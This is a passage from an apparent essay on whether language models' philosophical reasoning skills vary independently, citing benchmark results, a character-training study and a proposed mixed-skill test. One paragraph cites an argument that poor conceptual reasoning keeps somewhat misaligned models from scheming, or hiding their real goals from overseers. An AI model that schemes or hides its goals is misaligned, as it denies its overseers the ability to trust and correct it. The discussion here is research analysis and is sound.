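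But in these comparisons, "more reasoning" sometimes means a changed setting on one model and sometimes a second model with different training. In six of the ten LMCA pairs, Cooper and colleagues changed only a setting. Reasoning helped in three of those, hurt in two and made no difference in one. The gains on Epoch AI's index come from everything that changed between one model and the next, not just from switching on a reasoning mode.

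Most of the models in the table are also from 2025 or earlier. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, a period when reasoning models also spread. In a small 2026 evaluation, Claude Opus 4.8 ordered critiques better when it reasoned in writing before rating them. So the newest models may have learned to apply their reasoning to philosophy.

The results for noticing confusion are the hardest to explain by general capability alone, because reasoning often made models worse at it. If this happens because training rewards definite answers, noticing confusion would vary separately from other skills, but the difference would reflect models' dispositions as much as their abilities.

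### Training one skill and checking the others

The most direct test would be to train a model on one skill and see which others improve. If training it to spot false presuppositions also made it better at finding counterexamples, but not at mathematics, the two philosophical skills would probably have something in common. If no other skill improved, they would be more independent.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, although they trained a preference and not a philosophical skill. They wanted models to avoid large gambles with their own resources, for example by taking a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100. One copy of a model received a written description of a cautious character, and another copy learned to answer the same way without seeing it. The researchers then checked for side effects, partly with LMCA.

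The training greatly changed the choices about money made by Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google, but barely changed its judgement of arguments. Early in training, the model chose the appropriately cautious option about 10% of the time. By the end, the twelve trained versions chose it 65% to 86% of the time. The average rating error on LMCA was 0.355 before training and 0.341 to 0.357 afterwards. For the larger Gemma-4-31B, the error was 0.318 before and 0.310 to 0.324 afterwards.

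So training can change what a model prefers without measurably changing how well it judges arguments. All four models in the study also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, and they agreed somewhat less with evidential decision theory on DTBench's attitude questions. The smallest model's agreement fell from 63% to between 48% and 57%. These questions have no objectively correct answers, so lower agreement is a change of attitude rather than a loss of skill.

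A control in the same study may be more informative. Dhoot and colleagues trained another version of each model to be a friendly keeper of a small-town mineral museum, a role unrelated to risk or philosophy. These versions were worse at weighing arguments, with the rating error rising from 0.355 to 0.378 on the smaller Gemma and from 0.318 to 0.347 on the larger one. Their general knowledge held up, and they did about as well as the cautious versions on two multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge.

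This does not establish a selective loss of skill. The researchers trained only one museum keeper per model, and the uncertainty ranges before and after training overlap slightly. The formats also differed: the knowledge tests required a single letter, while LMCA required step-by-step reasoning and seven ratings. Training a model to chat about fluorite might make it worse at any long, structured answer. A multitrait-multimethod design could rule this out by adding a knowledge test with long answers and an argument test with short ones.

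Researchers have also trained philosophical or related skills directly. Qwen 3.6-27B became better at judging critiques after training on expert ratings, and other small models learned to find more counterexamples or to abstain when information was missing. But these studies mostly tested the trained skill, with sound items or answerable questions as controls, so they don't show whether the training also improved other philosophical skills.

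Whether the skills vary independently matters for Cooper and colleagues' hope of making AI safer by selectively improving its conceptual reasoning. In the LessWrong post *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that this would backfire. In williawa's view, poor conceptual reasoning is much of what stops today's somewhat misaligned models from scheming, or hiding their real goals from the people who oversee them. williawa calls this relative weakness "almost orthogonal to overall capabilities".

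This can be true even though LMCA scores have been found to follow general capability. If a relative weakness is a shortfall from the score that a model's general capability would predict, it will have almost no correlation with general capability, because the prediction already accounts for it. The important questions are how large the shortfalls are and whether training can remove them without also raising other abilities. Both the case for selective improvement and williawa's case against it assume that training can do this to a useful degree. If it can't, improving conceptual reasoning would mostly mean making models more capable in general.

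### Knowing which skill to use

A holist could object that these tests miss the most important part of philosophical judgement, which is knowing which skill to use when. Suppose someone says, "Nobody is ever unselfish, because people always do what they most want to do." A model that is good at finding counterexamples might describe a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends. The speaker will reply that saving his friends was what the soldier most wanted. A better response would be to point out the unstated premise that doing what you most want is always selfish. Whether a desire is selfish normally depends on what you want, and wanting to save your friends isn't selfish.

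A model could do well on separate tests of all nine skills and still resort to the soldier example, because each test specifies which skill to use. Separate tests therefore don't measure whether the model can choose the right skill without being prompted.

Some of the skills overlap. Analysing a concept involves looking for counterexamples, and weighing a critique often involves finding the premise it attacks, so scores on some of the tests should be correlated even among equally capable models. Some holists might go further and say that the skills can't be separated at all, but testing overlapping skills separately can still be useful. Long division involves subtraction, for example, but a pupil who fails only at division needs different help from one who fails at both.

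The problem of choosing a skill has a more direct answer, which is to test it. A tester could collect 120 short texts, with 20 in each of six groups:

- definitions that have a counterexample
- arguments that depend on a doubtful unstated premise
- questions with a false presupposition
- arguments that equivocate
- problems with a missing condition
- texts with nothing wrong

The model would get them in random order, each in a new conversation, with only the question "What do you think of this?" Another copy of the model would get the same texts with an instruction to use the relevant skill. Here are two invented models:

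| | Correct when told which skill to use | Correct when not told |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% |
| Model B | 65% | 60% |

Model A would rank higher on separate tests, but Model B would be more useful to someone who doesn't know what is wrong with an argument. Results for single skills suggest that large gaps like Model A's are realistic. For example, o4-mini reported most of the faults in Li and colleagues' mathematics problems when told to check, but hardly any without that instruction.

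Some texts should also be open to more than one criticism, because choosing well often means ignoring a small fault to address a serious one. Experts could rate each criticism, as they do in LMCA. For the argument about selfishness, the criticism about the soldier would get a low rating and the one about the unstated premise a high rating, so a model would get little credit for a vivid example that doesn't refute the argument.

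The holist's objection would be much weaker if a model's separate scores predicted its results on the mixed test. But if models with the same separate scores did very differently on the mixed test, knowing which skill to use should be listed as a tenth skill.
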